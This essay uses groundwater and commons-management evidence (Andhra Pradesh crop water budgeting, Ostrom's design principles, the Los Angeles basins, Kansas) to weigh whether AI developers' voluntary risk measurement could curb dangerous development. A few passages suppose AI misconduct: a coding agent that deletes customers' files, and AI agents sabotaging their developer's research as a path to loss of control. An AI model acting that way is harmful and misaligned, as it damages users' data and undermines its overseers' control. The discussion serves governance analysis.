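Nobody has tested information and payments side by side on the same farmers, so the difference in their results partly reflects differences in location, crops and measurement methods. It is still large enough to be informative. The French farmers, who received only figures, saved no detectable amount of water on average. Communities that also had workshops and paid monitors achieved modest reductions, while the Gujarat payments cut metered pumping by more than a fifth. A reasonable guess is that measurement alone would reduce average use modestly or not at all, with a real chance that some users would respond by taking more.

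Several features of the trials make it uncertain how far this guess applies to AI developers. A villager who pumps less barely affects the water table, so she has little reason to act on a bad reading unless many others do too. A leading AI company can change the shared risk by itself, which gives it more reason to respond to its own figures. Coordination, which many communities in Ceará found too difficult, should also be easier among a handful of such companies. However, competition for customers, which the villagers largely don't face, makes restraint less likely.

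The monitoring programmes ran for 12 to 15 months, and effects could grow or fade over a longer period. The new water rules in the Indian villages might take several seasons to affect pumping, and the response to payments in Gujarat grew from month to month, perhaps because farmers came to trust that the money would arrive. In Brazil, though, monitoring was already declining before the end of the first year, and the researchers elsewhere did not follow communities long enough to learn whether monitoring continued after the payments to monitors stopped.

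Outsiders also chose the measurements, trained the monitors and, in most places, chased up the reports. Developers who measure themselves would have to do this without a neutral organiser, and they have far more to gain than a village monitor from reporting a favourable result.

Choosing communities at random also has a drawback here. The experiments measure the effect of bringing monitoring to people who had not taken it up themselves, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures voluntarily. Companies that volunteer may be more willing to act on what they measure, or they may volunteer because they expect the numbers to do them little harm.

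## The farmer-run groundwater project in Andhra Pradesh

From 2003 to 2013, farmers in drought-prone parts of Andhra Pradesh measured their own groundwater and shared the results with one another through the Andhra Pradesh Farmer-Managed Groundwater Systems project (APFAMGS). Nobody set a limit on their water use. The project is the nearest thing to a full-scale test of shared self-measurement without enforcement, although its organisers did not choose the villages at random.

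### From drilling wells to monitoring them

The project grew out of APWELL, a scheme that had increased pumping. The Dutch government funded APWELL from 1995 to 2003, and it drilled 3,462 wells for about 14,000 poor farming families. *Smallholders and sustainable wells* (Das and Burke, 2013), an account by people involved in the work, reports that by the time the wells were ready, scientists and officials had realised the wells would help to deplete the groundwater. In 1999, APWELL's staff began teaching farmers to monitor groundwater. They also tried metering the wells, a first for the state, but this failed, so the later pumping figures are estimates.

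When APWELL closed, the Dutch embassy funded APFAMGS directly. India then decided to accept aid from fewer foreign governments, and in August 2004 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) took over, with a budget of $6.8 million. A local charity called BIRDS ran the project with eight partner organisations. FAO's main phase ended in August 2009, and a successor project on adapting to climate change lasted until the end of 2013.

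The project covered seven districts and 661 villages, which the organisers grouped into 63 hydrological units, each being the land that drains into one stream. Most units covered between 1,000 and 10,000 hectares. The rock beneath them is mainly granite, which stores little water. Nearly all the rain falls between June and October, so the groundwater present at the end of October has to last most of the way to the next monsoon. Estimates of participation range from 6,500 households to half a million farmers, depending on what counts as taking part.

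### From the rain gauge to the crop plan

At eight every morning, volunteers read the project's 203 rain gauges. Every two weeks, they lowered a probe on a marked cable into each of about 2,000 wells until it beeped on touching water. They measured the water level once with the pump off and again after the pump had run for four hours. At about 700 wells, they also used a stopwatch to time how long the pump took to fill a 100-litre drum. A pump that fills the drum in 40 seconds delivers 9 cubic metres an hour.

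The volunteers were unpaid and had to complete a training course first. They recorded the readings in a booklet and copied them onto large boards at schools, council offices and road junctions. Farmers met every fortnight at "water schools", where they learned how rain, rock and pumping affect their wells.

These readings described the aquifer and a sample of the pumps. Before the dry-season planting, staff and volunteers also asked each farmer what he or she meant to grow from November to May. They then invited every groundwater user in the unit to a workshop, where a volunteer went through the farmers by name and showed what each planned to plant. After sowing, a survey recorded what they had actually planted. The workshop let farmers learn their neighbours' plans before anyone had acted on them, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves of past models don't show what either company plans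 to do.

After the workshop, each farmer was free to choose. The project set no water quota, did not restrict new wells or thirsty crops, and did not penalize farmers who ignored the budget.

### A crop water budget, worked through

The workshop used a spreadsheet in Telugu, the local language. It estimated how much rain had reached the aquifer, subtracted what farmers had already pumped, and compared the remainder with the water the planned crops would need. The budget below is for an invented unit of 2,000 hectares. It assumes that 11 percent of rain reaches the aquifer, the recharge rate the project used for granite without clay.

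| Step | Calculation | Cubic metres |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, June to October | 20 million m² × 0.5 m of rain × 11% | 1,100,000 |
| Pumping, June to October | 150 wells × 10 m³ an hour × 4 hours × 80 days | −480,000 |
| Surplus at the end of October | | 620,000 |
| Available for farming | 80% of the surplus; the rest is for homes and industry | 496,000 |
| Expected recharge, November to May | 20 million m² × 0.06 m of rain × 11% | +132,000 |
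| Planned rice | 40 hectares × 12,000 m³ | −480,000 |
| Planned groundnut | 50 hectares × 5,000 m³ | −250,000 |
| Projected balance at the end of May | | −102,000 |

The farmers then tried to remove the shortfall by changing the numbers on the screen. Each hectare switched from rice to groundnut saves 7,000 cubic metres of water, so switching 15 of the 40 hectares would be enough. According to Das and Burke, most participants started with the water-intensive crops. Some changed the expected rainfall instead. In this example, raising it from 60 to 107 millimetres would also balance the budget, with no reduction in rice.

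The result is very sensitive to the recharge rate, which depends on a hydrologist's assessment of the rock. The project used 8 percent for granite with clay. At that rate, the shortfall grows to 378,000 cubic metres, and switching all the rice to groundnut would not eliminate it. A village with excellent rain gauges and honest volunteers could therefore still badly misjudge how much water it could safely use.

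### What the project's own figures show

The early praise came largely from *Andhra Pradesh Farmer Managed Groundwater Systems* (2008), FAO's evaluation of a project that it funded itself. A four-person team spent 12 days in India, including about four days in the field, and called the project very successful. The team interviewed staff, partner organisations and farmers who had taken part, but did not have time to talk to farmers who hadn't.

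About 7,000 people took part in crop water budgeting in 2005, and about 12,000 in each of the next two years, which by FAO's count was half of all groundwater users. The project reported that 82 percent of participants changed their crops afterwards in 2005, 74 percent in 2006 and 70 percent in 2007. The survey used for this kind of figure compared what farmers sowed with what they had said they would sow. It had no comparison group of farmers elsewhere, who may also change their plans before sowing, for instance when they see how much water is in the well. Changing crops also does not necessarily save water.

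The evaluation also reported that groundwater balances improved in 57 percent of 58 units between 2006–07 and 2007–08, and worsened in only 9 percent. For four units it gave the underlying estimates, in millions of cubic metres:

| Unit | Recharge, 2005–06 | 2006–07 | 2007–08 | Pumping, 2005–06 | 2006–07 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diguvayetigadda | 5.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
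| Rallavagu | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Peddavagu | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Erravanka | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 5.0 |

In the last year, total pumping in these units fell by 31 percent, but recharge rose by 65 percent. Good rain fills the aquifer and reduces the need to irrigate, so farmers might have pumped less anyway. The previous year is a harder test because recharge fell in all four units. Pumping hardly changed in Rallavagu and Peddavagu, fell by 7 percent in Erravanka and more than doubled in Diguvayetigadda. Budgeting was still new to many of these farmers, but there is no sign in the figures that they held back when water was scarcest.

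The evaluators themselves questioned the assumptions and baselines behind the project's claims to have saved water and fertiliser, and did not get satisfactory answers. They were also unsure how much of the change in crops was due to the project. These are serious doubts about the central claim, and they seem inconsistent with the report's glowing conclusions.

Das and Burke had data up to 2010 and 2011. Between 2006 and 2010, the number of wells in use fell by 14 percent (they give 17), from 25,112 to 21,530, while the area irrigated from wells grew by 60 percent. To keep total water use level, farmers would have had to cut their use per hectare by 38 percent. They did adopt sprinklers, drip pipes and other ways of saving water, but Das and Burke concede that the farmers may have pumped more from fewer wells. Even the area under rice grew, partly because some of the land had gained access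 to canal water.

Water levels rose in 35 of the 63 units between 2005 and 2011, held steady in 18 and fell in 10. Yet the project estimated that farmers in 50 units were pumping more water than the aquifer received. These findings can hardly both be right, since water levels should fall in an aquifer that loses more than it gains for six years. The budgets may have understated recharge, or the monitored wells may have been unrepresentative. After ten years of careful readings, it was still unclear whether most villages were pumping water faster than it was replenished.

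### Rain, prices and neighbouring villages

The FAO team had hoped that a World Bank study would settle the question of cause. The Bank carried out the study with the Delhi School of Economics and the university in Hyderabad while the project was still running. *Deep Wells and Prudence* (2010), which reported the results, gave a favourable account. Two years later, Verma and colleagues published a "reality check" for IWMI-Tata, a water-policy programme of the International Water Management Institute. By 2013, Das and Burke were rebutting claims that the farmers' data were inaccurate and that the village committees had collapsed when FAO left.

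In a fuller review, *Participatory Management and Sustainable Use of Groundwater* (2021), Reddy, Pavelic and Reddy drew on the earlier studies, government records and visits to five villages five years after the project ended. They had hoped to use the farmers' own readings, but found the quality inadequate for their purposes.

They turned instead to 1,565 government observation wells in five of the seven districts. From 2000 to 2017, the water level before the monsoon fell by an average of about 0.2 metres a year. It followed the rain, falling until about 2004, recovering until about 2007 and then falling again. This suggests that rain affected the water level far more than the project did. But the wells are a weak test of the project, which covered less than a tenth of the land outside the canal systems in those districts. Even if its farmers had cut pumping by 20 percent, total pumping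 outside the canal systems would have fallen by only about 2 percent.

Studies of the project's own units provide better evidence. A 2009 World Bank case profile found that pumping had decreased in only 24 of the 63 units since 2005. A later study found a decrease of at least 20 percent in 17 units between 2006 and 2011, which Reddy and colleagues attributed to above-average rain. The most direct comparison was a 2014 farm survey in Nalgonda district, which found no significant difference in groundwater use between farmers in the project and farmers outside it. The survey covered only five villages, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, but it probably would have detected a very large one.

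Crop prices are another rival explanation. Farmers throughout the region were moving into fruit, vegetables and other crops that sold well, while groundnut, a traditional crop, fetched poor prices. Anyone who compared a project village before and after would credit the water budget with changes the market had caused. Other incentives worked against the project, because the government supported the price of rice and supplied free or cheap electricity for pumping. Government subsidies covered 75 to 90 percent of the cost of drip pipes and sprinklers.

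The project had also built 48 structures to channel more rain into the ground. According to Das and Burke, water levels near some of them rose 3.4 metres more than levels elsewhere. Rising water levels could therefore be due to these structures rather than to restraint.

Reddy and colleagues credit the project with changing how farmers behaved. Villages in the project adopted efficient irrigation more widely than neighbouring villages and were better able to withstand drought. The farmers learned to grow more with each litre, but their overall use of groundwater did not fall.

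### What lasted and who was left out

Das and Burke found that 82 percent of the farmers they surveyed were still involved in the village committees or their networks two years after FAO withdrew. The networks had also held a round of crop water budgeting in 2010 without the project's support. When Reddy and colleagues visited, farmers in some villages still planned crops informally from what they had learned, but were not collecting new data. Peer pressure from committed farmers had not been enough to sustain collective restraint without rules or incentives. Even the habits that survived are hard to credit to APFAMGS alone, because officials deliberately chose the same villages for later government programmes. India has since adopted participatory management nationally.

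The project worked only with farmers who owned wells, fewer than half of those in the region. Farmers without wells had little reason to help replenish the aquifer, because they gained nothing from it unless a neighbour sold or gave them water. Among well owners, the poorest had the shallowest wells, which ran dry first. The FAO evaluators also noted that the new methods seemed to need fewer hired workers, which could hurt landless labourers. An arrangement among AI developers would leave out far more people, because almost everyone exposed to the risk is outside the companies.

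Three other schemes in Andhra Pradesh combined awareness with rules. Villagers restricted new wells, and well owners agreed to share water with neighbours who had none. Reddy and colleagues report that these rules clearly stopped the drilling of new wells and that more households got water. The comparison with APFAMGS is imperfect because outside organisations put great effort into these schemes and offered subsidised pipes and irrigation equipment, which attracted some villagers more than the cause did. Still, drilling continued in the APFAMGS districts as a whole, and we would expect this difference if information limits total use only when combined with rules.

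### Why a farmer would choose to plant less rice

Farmers in the project villages began planting a wider range of crops and considering the water budget when choosing them, even if total pumping did not change. They seem to have paid attention to the budget to avoid losses. They told Reddy and colleagues that when they planted too much of a water-intensive crop in a dry year, they lost the crop and the income from it.

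Suppose a farmer can earn 40,000 rupees from a hectare of rice if the well lasts until harvest, but loses the 20,000 she spent on it if the well runs dry. Groundnut earns 25,000 and is safe. If p is the chance that the water lasts, rice is the better choice only when

40,000p − 20,000(1 − p) > 25,000

which means that p must be above 75 percent. A farmer who believes that her well has an 80 percent chance of lasting will plant rice, for an expected 28,000 rupees. If the workshop persuades her that the chance is only 60 percent, rice is worth 16,000 and she will plant groundnut. She doesn't need to care about the aquifer or trust her neighbours, and nobody has to threaten her with a fine.

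This explains the farmers' behaviour more easily than a theory of cooperation does, but it limits what the measurements can achieve. If enough of a farmer's neighbours switch to groundnut, the chance that her well will last may return to 80 percent, and rice becomes her best choice again. The motive protects this year's harvest but does much less for the aquifer over ten years. A reliable forecast can also help people use a resource right up to its limit. In a wet year, the same budget shows farmers that rice is safe to plant, and Reddy and colleagues report that farmers grew profitable, water-intensive crops when there was more water.

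### The equivalent for an AI developer

An AI developer would have the farmer's motive if its measurements showed that going ahead would soon damage its own business. Suppose tests show that a new coding agent deletes customers' files once per thousand tasks. The company has a selfish reason to delay the release, because customers would leave and might sue. If it traces the fault to a particular training method and shares what it found, its rivals have a selfish reason to avoid that method too. Kaplan is concerned that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents. Such flaws are a hazard of this kind, and information about them could change companies' behaviour without an agreement.

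A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is different because it may work perfectly for every paying customer. Measuring this ability precisely gives the developer no such reason to wait, unless liability or regulation would make the developer pay for a disaster. The loss of control that Pachocki and Kaplan worry about falls in between. A developer whose AI agents sabotage its research will suffer first, but by the time it notices, others may be in danger too.

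The farmer could also switch from rice to groundnut and still earn a living from the same field. A developer that decides against training a more powerful model needs another use for its chips and staff, such as making existing models cheaper to run or more dependable. The more profitable that work is, the less money the developer loses by holding back. If customers will pay only for the most capable model on the market, the developer has no such alternative and will find it much harder to act on a warning.

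The timing of the crop water budget is worth copying. Farmers disclosed their plans before planting, when they could still easily change them. Developers could likewise tell one another, or a trusted third party, what they intended to train in the next six months, and the third party could add up the plans. It would then need a figure to compare with the total, and the analogy is weakest here. Villagers had an estimate, though a disputable one, of how fast rain replenished their aquifer. Research on monitoring and control replenishes the safety margin in roughly the same way, but nobody can say how much more capability a year of such research makes safe.

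Some of the developers' measurements will probably also be reassuring. If a company's tests showed that its next model would fall well short of dangerous capabilities, the company would have a sound reason to train it sooner, just as farmers had a reason to plant rice when the aquifer was full.

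## Ostrom's conditions for monitoring that lasts

Within five years of the Andhra Pradesh project's end, farmers in the villages that Reddy and colleagues visited had stopped taking readings. Elsewhere, people have policed shared pastures and irrigation canals for centuries at their own expense. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared long-lived arrangements in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines with others that had failed or looked fragile. The ones that lasted had eight features in common, which she called design principles:

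1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules on use suit local conditions and match what users contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and depend on how serious the offence is and why it happened.
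6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Large systems have several layers, so that farmers on a side canal run their own affairs within rules for the whole river.

Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and was not yet willing to say that every one was necessary. Among her cases, the systems that lasted met every principle that applied to them, and the failures met three at most. But she drew up the list to summarise most of the successes, so only the remaining cases test it.

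### Good monitoring without a boundary

In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, crews launched half-mile nets from a beach with room for two at a time. The villagers put every net in a fixed sequence that gave each crew its turn at the best hours and spots, and anyone on the beach could see whose turn it was. Three murders took place in the village during the two years Paul Alexander spent there, but he never saw a dispute about the order.

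The fishers could not control the number of nets. Between 20 and 30 would have made the best use of the beach, but the village had 32 in 1933 and about 100 by 1971, when the fishers used each net an average of seven times that year. Each net had eight shares. With 20 nets, two brothers who split their father's share would each receive 1/320 of the annual catch, but a brother who took a share in a 21st net would receive 1/168. A 1933 law capped the number of nets, but some owners persuaded officials not to enforce it. The fishers followed a well-monitored rule about turns and still lost much of their profit, because they had no enforceable rule to keep new nets out.

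### Why it pays to watch

Monitoring takes time, and catching a cheat benefits everyone, so economists would expect each user to leave the job to somebody else. Ostrom argues that well-designed rules make monitoring easy and reward those who do it.

In many irrigation systems, farmers take turns drawing water from a canal. The farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, and the next farmer, waiting nearby, would like to start early. Each prevents the other from cheating without making a special trip. Villages that employ guards often pay them by results. Guards on the Spanish canals keep part of the fines, and guards in Japanese mountain villages keep the sake they collect from offenders. The users can also dismiss a guard who is not doing the job.

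A farmer who watches the others also learns how many of them are keeping the rules. In Ostrom's account, users make a conditional commitment to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do. This gives them a reason to monitor, since they can't act on the commitment without knowing how the others behave. Even a patrol that catches nobody is useful, because the farmer learns from it that it is safe to keep complying.

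Ostrom calls the result "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term Margaret Levi coined to describe taxpayers. Most people pay their taxes without anyone forcing them, but they do so partly because they believe that others pay and that the authorities can catch those who don't.

Compliance of this kind is more forgiving than grim trigger, the strategy in which one defection ends cooperation for good. Ostrom never saw users in the field follow grim trigger. How much cheating a group can tolerate depends on how much damage one cheat can do. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka was stealing wood from the commons. The thieves tried to limit what they took, and inspectors who saw them kept quiet, confident that the trouble was temporary and that the forest would survive. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, a drought made it very tempting to break the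 dikes and take water. A single breach could do great harm, and the villagers did not trust even the guards, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

### Small fines, disputes and outside authorities

Penalties for a first offence are surprisingly low in the long-lived systems. Suppose ten farmers share a canal. The first steals water whenever he can, the second steals if she knows of one thief, the third if he knows of two, and so on. The first farmer's theft then leads all ten to steal, but if a small fine stops him, the other nine don't steal either.

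A small fine can be enough because it also shows the offender that the monitors catch people, and therefore that others are probably complying. A heavy fine on someone who has had a bad year may only cause resentment. Penalties rise for repeat offenders, in some places as far as banishment. In laboratory experiments, too, fines worked best when players had first agreed on them.

Even honest users disagree about what a rule requires. Ostrom's example is a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canals. One family might send a child, another might send a grandfather, and a third might count four hours of work as a day. If nobody can settle such questions easily, the families that send their strongest workers start to feel like fools, and soon only children and old people turn up. Rules on measurement raise similar questions, such as which tests count and who has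 to take them.

Monitoring by users also depends on whether the government recognises their rules. In Nova Scotia, fishing villages had their own rules on who could fish where and with what gear, but the Canadian authorities did not recognise these rules and were drawing up uniform ones for the whole coast. A fisher who dislikes a local rule can then appeal to the government against those who enforce it. Ostrom classed the Nova Scotian arrangement as fragile for this reason, although its members monitored one another well.

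### The Los Angeles groundwater basins

The origins of the Spanish and Japanese rules are lost, but Ostrom was able to follow rules being developed around Los Angeles, where she attended pumpers' meetings and read their memoranda in about 1960. The pumpers included cities, private water companies and oil companies. They all had good reason to pump, since by 1985 an acre-foot of groundwater (about 1,230 cubic metres) cost $134 to raise and an acre-foot of imported water cost $240. If they took too much, the water-bearing gravel could compact, and near the coast seawater could enter and ruin the basin.

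California law encouraged water users to hurry. Landowners above a basin had first claim to its water, and a company that sold the water elsewhere was entitled only to the surplus. But a company that openly took more than the surplus for five years gained a right superior to the landowners'. Nobody knew whether a surplus existed, because nobody knew how much water a basin could safely supply or how much others were pumping. Lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend their claims later.

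The first settlement came in the Raymond Basin, where the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. Pasadena tried and failed to negotiate a joint reduction in pumping in the 1930s, so it sued in 1937. The court asked state engineers to examine the basin. In 1943 they reported that the parties were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, though the basin could safely yield only 21,900.

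For the first time, the parties had a common set of facts, and they knew that a judge would impose a solution if they did not agree on one. In Ostrom's simplified version of the bargaining, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and the other producers pump 18,000, and the total must fall to 22,000. If the judge favours the landowners, the others drop to 10,000, a loss of 44 percent. If the judge favours the others, the landowners drop to 4,000, a loss of 67 percent. If everyone cuts by the same proportion, each side loses 27 percent and avoids the risk of a larger loss. Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to make similar proportional cuts, and in December 1944 the judge made it binding on all of them.

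The West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case. Inland producers believed that salt in the coastal wells was a local problem until a joint study in 1944 found sea water in wells all along the coast and no natural barrier to stop it. The producers then formed an association, which shared the cost of technical studies, opened its minutes to its members and sent them a weekly newsletter. In 1945, three of the producers began a lawsuit that named about 500 parties, although 19 of those parties took 85 percent of the water.

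The state engineers put the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet a year. By 1952 the producers were pumping 90,000, and even those who favoured a reduction would not accept a cut of two-thirds. Their own engineers advised that everyone could manage a cut of 25 to 30 percent. The association's negotiators therefore drafted a contract under which nobody who signed had to cut until the holders of 80 percent of the rights had also signed and the court had approved. A company could sign without fear of being the only one to cut its pumping. By November 1954, the holders of 82.5 percent had signed.

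The contract based each party's share on its pumping in 1949 instead of 1944. This penalised the California Water Service Company, which had helped to start the lawsuit and had not increased its pumping since. Any limit based on recent use rewards those who increase their use during negotiations. The company refused to sign but kept to its allocation. The city of Hawthorne also refused, and by 1960 was pumping at least 2,250 acre-feet more than its allocation. It saved at least $100,000 while its neighbours' water levels suffered. In 1961 the court turned a final version of the contract into an order that also bound those who had not signed. Hawthorne complied after appealing and losing.

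Producers in the neighbouring Central Basin watched all this and saved time by commissioning a survey and agreeing on the main terms before they went to court:

| | Raymond Basin | West Basin | Central Basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 32 parties | About 500 parties | About 750 well owners |
| Lawsuit began | 1937 | 1945 | 1962 |
| Interim agreement | – | 1954 | 1962 |
| Final judgment | 1944 | 1961 | 1965 |
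| Reduction in pumping | 26%, to the safe yield | About 29%, to twice the safe yield | 20% |
| Cost of the settlement | About $300,000 | About $3 million | $450,000 |

In each basin, the court appointed a watermaster to monitor the agreement. Every party reports how much it pumps and receives an annual report listing everyone else's figures. The watermaster can calibrate the meters, and several agencies cross-check the records. The pumpers pay two-thirds of the cost and can ask the court to replace the watermaster. In the West Basin, monitoring cost $2.40 per acre-foot in 1985, or 1 percent of the price of imported water.

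The watermaster does not punish anyone. An official explained in 1960 that "we want to stay as neutral as possible". Any holder of water rights can take an offender to court, but publicity has usually been enough. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its allocation for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to its activities, and the company soon began to comply. Ostrom found that violations by the original parties were insignificant over a combined 107 years of operation in the three basins. The main exception was new pumpers without rights, whom the existing users had to take to court.

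### How much of this was voluntary

The pumpers chose the formula and paid for much of the research, and they negotiated for years without a regulator dictating the terms. But they negotiated under the threat of a judgment that could have been much worse for them, and they needed a court order to stop Hawthorne. Pasadena's earlier attempt, without a lawsuit, had failed.

The West Basin also provides a rough test of whether information alone reduces pumping. Its producers had an alarming report from 1944 and a weekly newsletter from 1946. Yet the rights they could claim from past use rose from about 44,000 acre-feet, based on 1944 figures, to about 64,000, based on 1949 figures, and by 1952 they were pumping 90,000. Shared information helped them reach an agreement, but pumping fell only once they had one. The race for legal rights may have hidden some effect of the information, because a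 company that cut back early risked a smaller share later.

Imported water was also reaching the area by the time the West Basin producers agreed to cut their pumping, so a company could pump less and still serve its customers, at a higher cost. It competed with its neighbours more for water than for sales, and did not risk losing customers to a rival that kept pumping.

Restraint did not balance the West Basin either. The final judgment allowed about 64,000 acre-feet a year, more than twice the safe yield, and the producers made up the difference by adding water. In 1959, local voters approved by four to one a new district that taxed pumping to pay for refilling the West and Central basins and injecting fresh water along the coast to keep out seawater. Pumpers might have agreed less readily if the only remedy had been to cut pumping to 30,000 acre-feet.

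A nearby failure suggests that a common factual record mattered. In 1964, the water agency for the Mojave region of San Bernardino County declared overuse an "unquestionable fact", while the state's water department denied that two of the largest sub-basins were overused. The region had no association in which large and small pumpers could debate the question. The agency sued in 1966 and tried to settle with the largest users, but political opposition led it to suspend the case in 1974. When Ostrom wrote, pumping there was still unlimited. Better data might not have been enough, because the region was also much bigger and more varied than the Los Angeles basins, and users of other aquifers kept extracting even when they agreed on the data.

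### Tests of the principles

In the broadest review, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) analysed 91 studies that had evaluated the principles, explicitly or implicitly, and concluded that the evidence supports them well. They also proposed a new version that splits the principles on boundaries, fit and monitoring into two parts each, as the Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* explains. The two monitoring parts cover watching the users and watching the resource.

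Evidence from Ethiopia supports conditional commitment. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups that manage forests. They used a game to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators. In the usual version of such a game, players say how much they would give to a joint fund for each amount a partner might give. A survey measured how much effort members put into monitoring. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and monitoring was one of the main ways conditional cooperators got others to cooperate.

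This is what Ostrom's theory predicts, but the influence could also run the other way. People in a well-run group see their neighbours cooperate and may become more willing to cooperate themselves. A later paper on Ethiopian forests, Rustagi's *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, rules out some other explanations. The benefits of rules appeared only in young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, and were largest in the species that suffer most from browsing. If the successful groups had better soil or more rain, their conifers, which cattle avoid, should have benefited too, but they did no better. Rustagi concludes that success takes both formal rules and civic-minded people who enforce them.

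Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005), in *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, made a stronger claim, that regular monitoring and punishment are necessary whatever else a group has going for it. An earlier conference version gives the counts, from a research programme covering 178 groups of forest users. The groups themselves judged whether their forests were doing well:

| Type of group | Forest doing well, sporadic enforcement | Forest doing well, frequent enforcement |
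|---|---|---|
| Little cooperation on other tasks | 19 of 60 (32%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Much cooperation on other tasks | 6 of 28 (21%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Low dependence on the forest | 7 of 24 (29%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| High dependence on the forest | 17 of 61 (28%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| No meetings or officials | 11 of 67 (16%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Meetings and officials | 14 of 25 (56%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |

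Groups that often enforced their rules were about twice as likely as other groups to report a healthy forest. Even groups whose members cooperated on many other tasks did badly if they rarely enforced the rules. But calling regular enforcement "necessary" is too strong, because more than a quarter of the groups with sporadic enforcement had forests that were doing well. The bottom two rows also weaken the claim. Among groups with meetings and officials, frequent enforcement made no statistically significant difference. Among groups that seldom enforced their rules, those with meetings and officials were more than three times as likely to do well as those without. Meetings and officials may matter as much as enforcement.

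Gibson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether enforcement improved forests or whether people guarded valuable forests more carefully, because they had visited few of the forests twice. When they considered all the factors together for the 71 groups with complete data, the effect of enforcement was no longer statistically significant. Chhatre and Agrawal (2008), in *Forest commons and local enforcement*, later used data from nine countries and found a strong link between local enforcement and forest regrowth, even after allowing for group size and the forest's size and commercial importance. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the link, but it remains unclear whether enforcement or regrowth came first.

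Selection bias affects the whole body of work. Ostrom chose her long-lived cases because they had lasted, and scholars are more likely to write about a village that manages its forest than about one that never tried. The Los Angeles basins are unusual even in California. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap counted 31 basins where users had gone to court to define their rights, 105 with weak management plans and 309 where landowners could pump without limit. Pumpers were more likely to agree on limits where the gains were large compared with the cost of reaching and running an agreement, which was higher in larger basins. Some of the success attributed to the design principles may therefore be due to the favourable conditions that made them worth adopting.

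The Los Angeles basins offer a comparison that avoids part of this problem. By Ostrom's assessment, they met only two of the principles during the pumping race and all eight after it, while the geology and many of the users stayed the same. The arrival of imported water is the main other change that could explain the improvement.

### From shared resources to the risks of new technologies

Each of Ostrom's cases lies within a single country, and the largest has about 15,000 users. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, an earlier paper, argues that the lessons still apply to international cooperation because users face the same kind of choice at either scale. *Design principles for global commons* (Stern 2011) considers both global resources and the risks of emerging technologies. Stern argues that the principles carry over to a considerable extent, but need changes and additions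 because these problems differ in several ways from managing a local fishery or forest. Stern sees the principles as a way to add self-governing, non-governmental institutions to the usual remedies of treaties, national regulation and market pricing.

The principle that monitors should answer to users may well need to change. Villagers who overgraze a pasture ruin their own livelihood, so a monitor who serves their interests will usually protect the pasture too. But the harm from a technology can fall on people who neither make it nor profit from it. If its makers appoint and pay the monitor, they can all follow a rule that suits them but endangers everyone else. A monitor of such risks would also have to answer to the people exposed to them.

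Users of a pasture can also tighten their rules after a bad season, but a rare disaster gives no such early warning. Boundaries are harder to maintain around a technology, too. Someone who pumps groundwater has to own or rent a well over the basin, but a new company can start developing a technology almost anywhere, much as new nets kept arriving on the beach at Mawelle.

Graduated sanctions work only if the group can survive a first offence. Yamanaka could overlook some stolen wood because the forest would recover. Where one violation could do lasting harm, a small fine afterwards comes too late, and users would need something closer to Shiwa's nightly patrols, which catch a breach in time to stop it.

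## Cases where users had the data and kept extracting

The Los Angeles pumpers had to go to court to get a shared record of how much each of them was pumping. Irrigators in western Kansas have had such a record for decades, and their water table has kept falling.

Kansas irrigators draw on the High Plains aquifer, which lies under parts of eight states from South Dakota to Texas. Every winter, state staff measure the water level in about 1,400 Kansas wells, and everyone with a water right must report each year's pumping. *2023 Status of the High Plains Aquifer in Kansas* (Whittemore, Butler and Wilson, 2023) reports that flow meters supplied the 2022 figures for 99.6 percent of the wells that reported any use in the state's groundwater management districts.

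Between 1996 and 2022, the water level fell by an average of 1.8 feet (55 centimetres) a year in the southwestern district, 0.6 feet in the western one and 0.5 feet in the northwestern one. The aquifer under the western district has lost 61 percent of its original thickness. Good rains in 2025 raised levels by about 0.2 feet across the region, though they still fell in the northwest and southwest. The Kansas Geological Survey's *Groundwater levels in the Kansas High Plains aquifer see first overall increase* describes the regional rise as the first since 2019. In one irrigation well near Goodland, the water was about 95 feet down in 1966 and 157 feet down in January 2026 (Buchanan 2026, *Assessing the water woes of western Kansas*).

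The measurements were good enough to act on. In the northwestern district, the amount farmers pump explains 89 percent of the variation in how much the water level changes each year. Whittemore and colleagues use this relationship to estimate that an 18 percent cut in pumping would hold levels steady there, possibly for a few decades. The southwestern district would need a 25 percent cut and the western district 32 percent. The researchers also cite economic studies that found farmers could pump 15 to 20 percent less without losing much income. However, a 2013 study had put the necessary cut at about 80 percent, which may have made restraint seem pointless.

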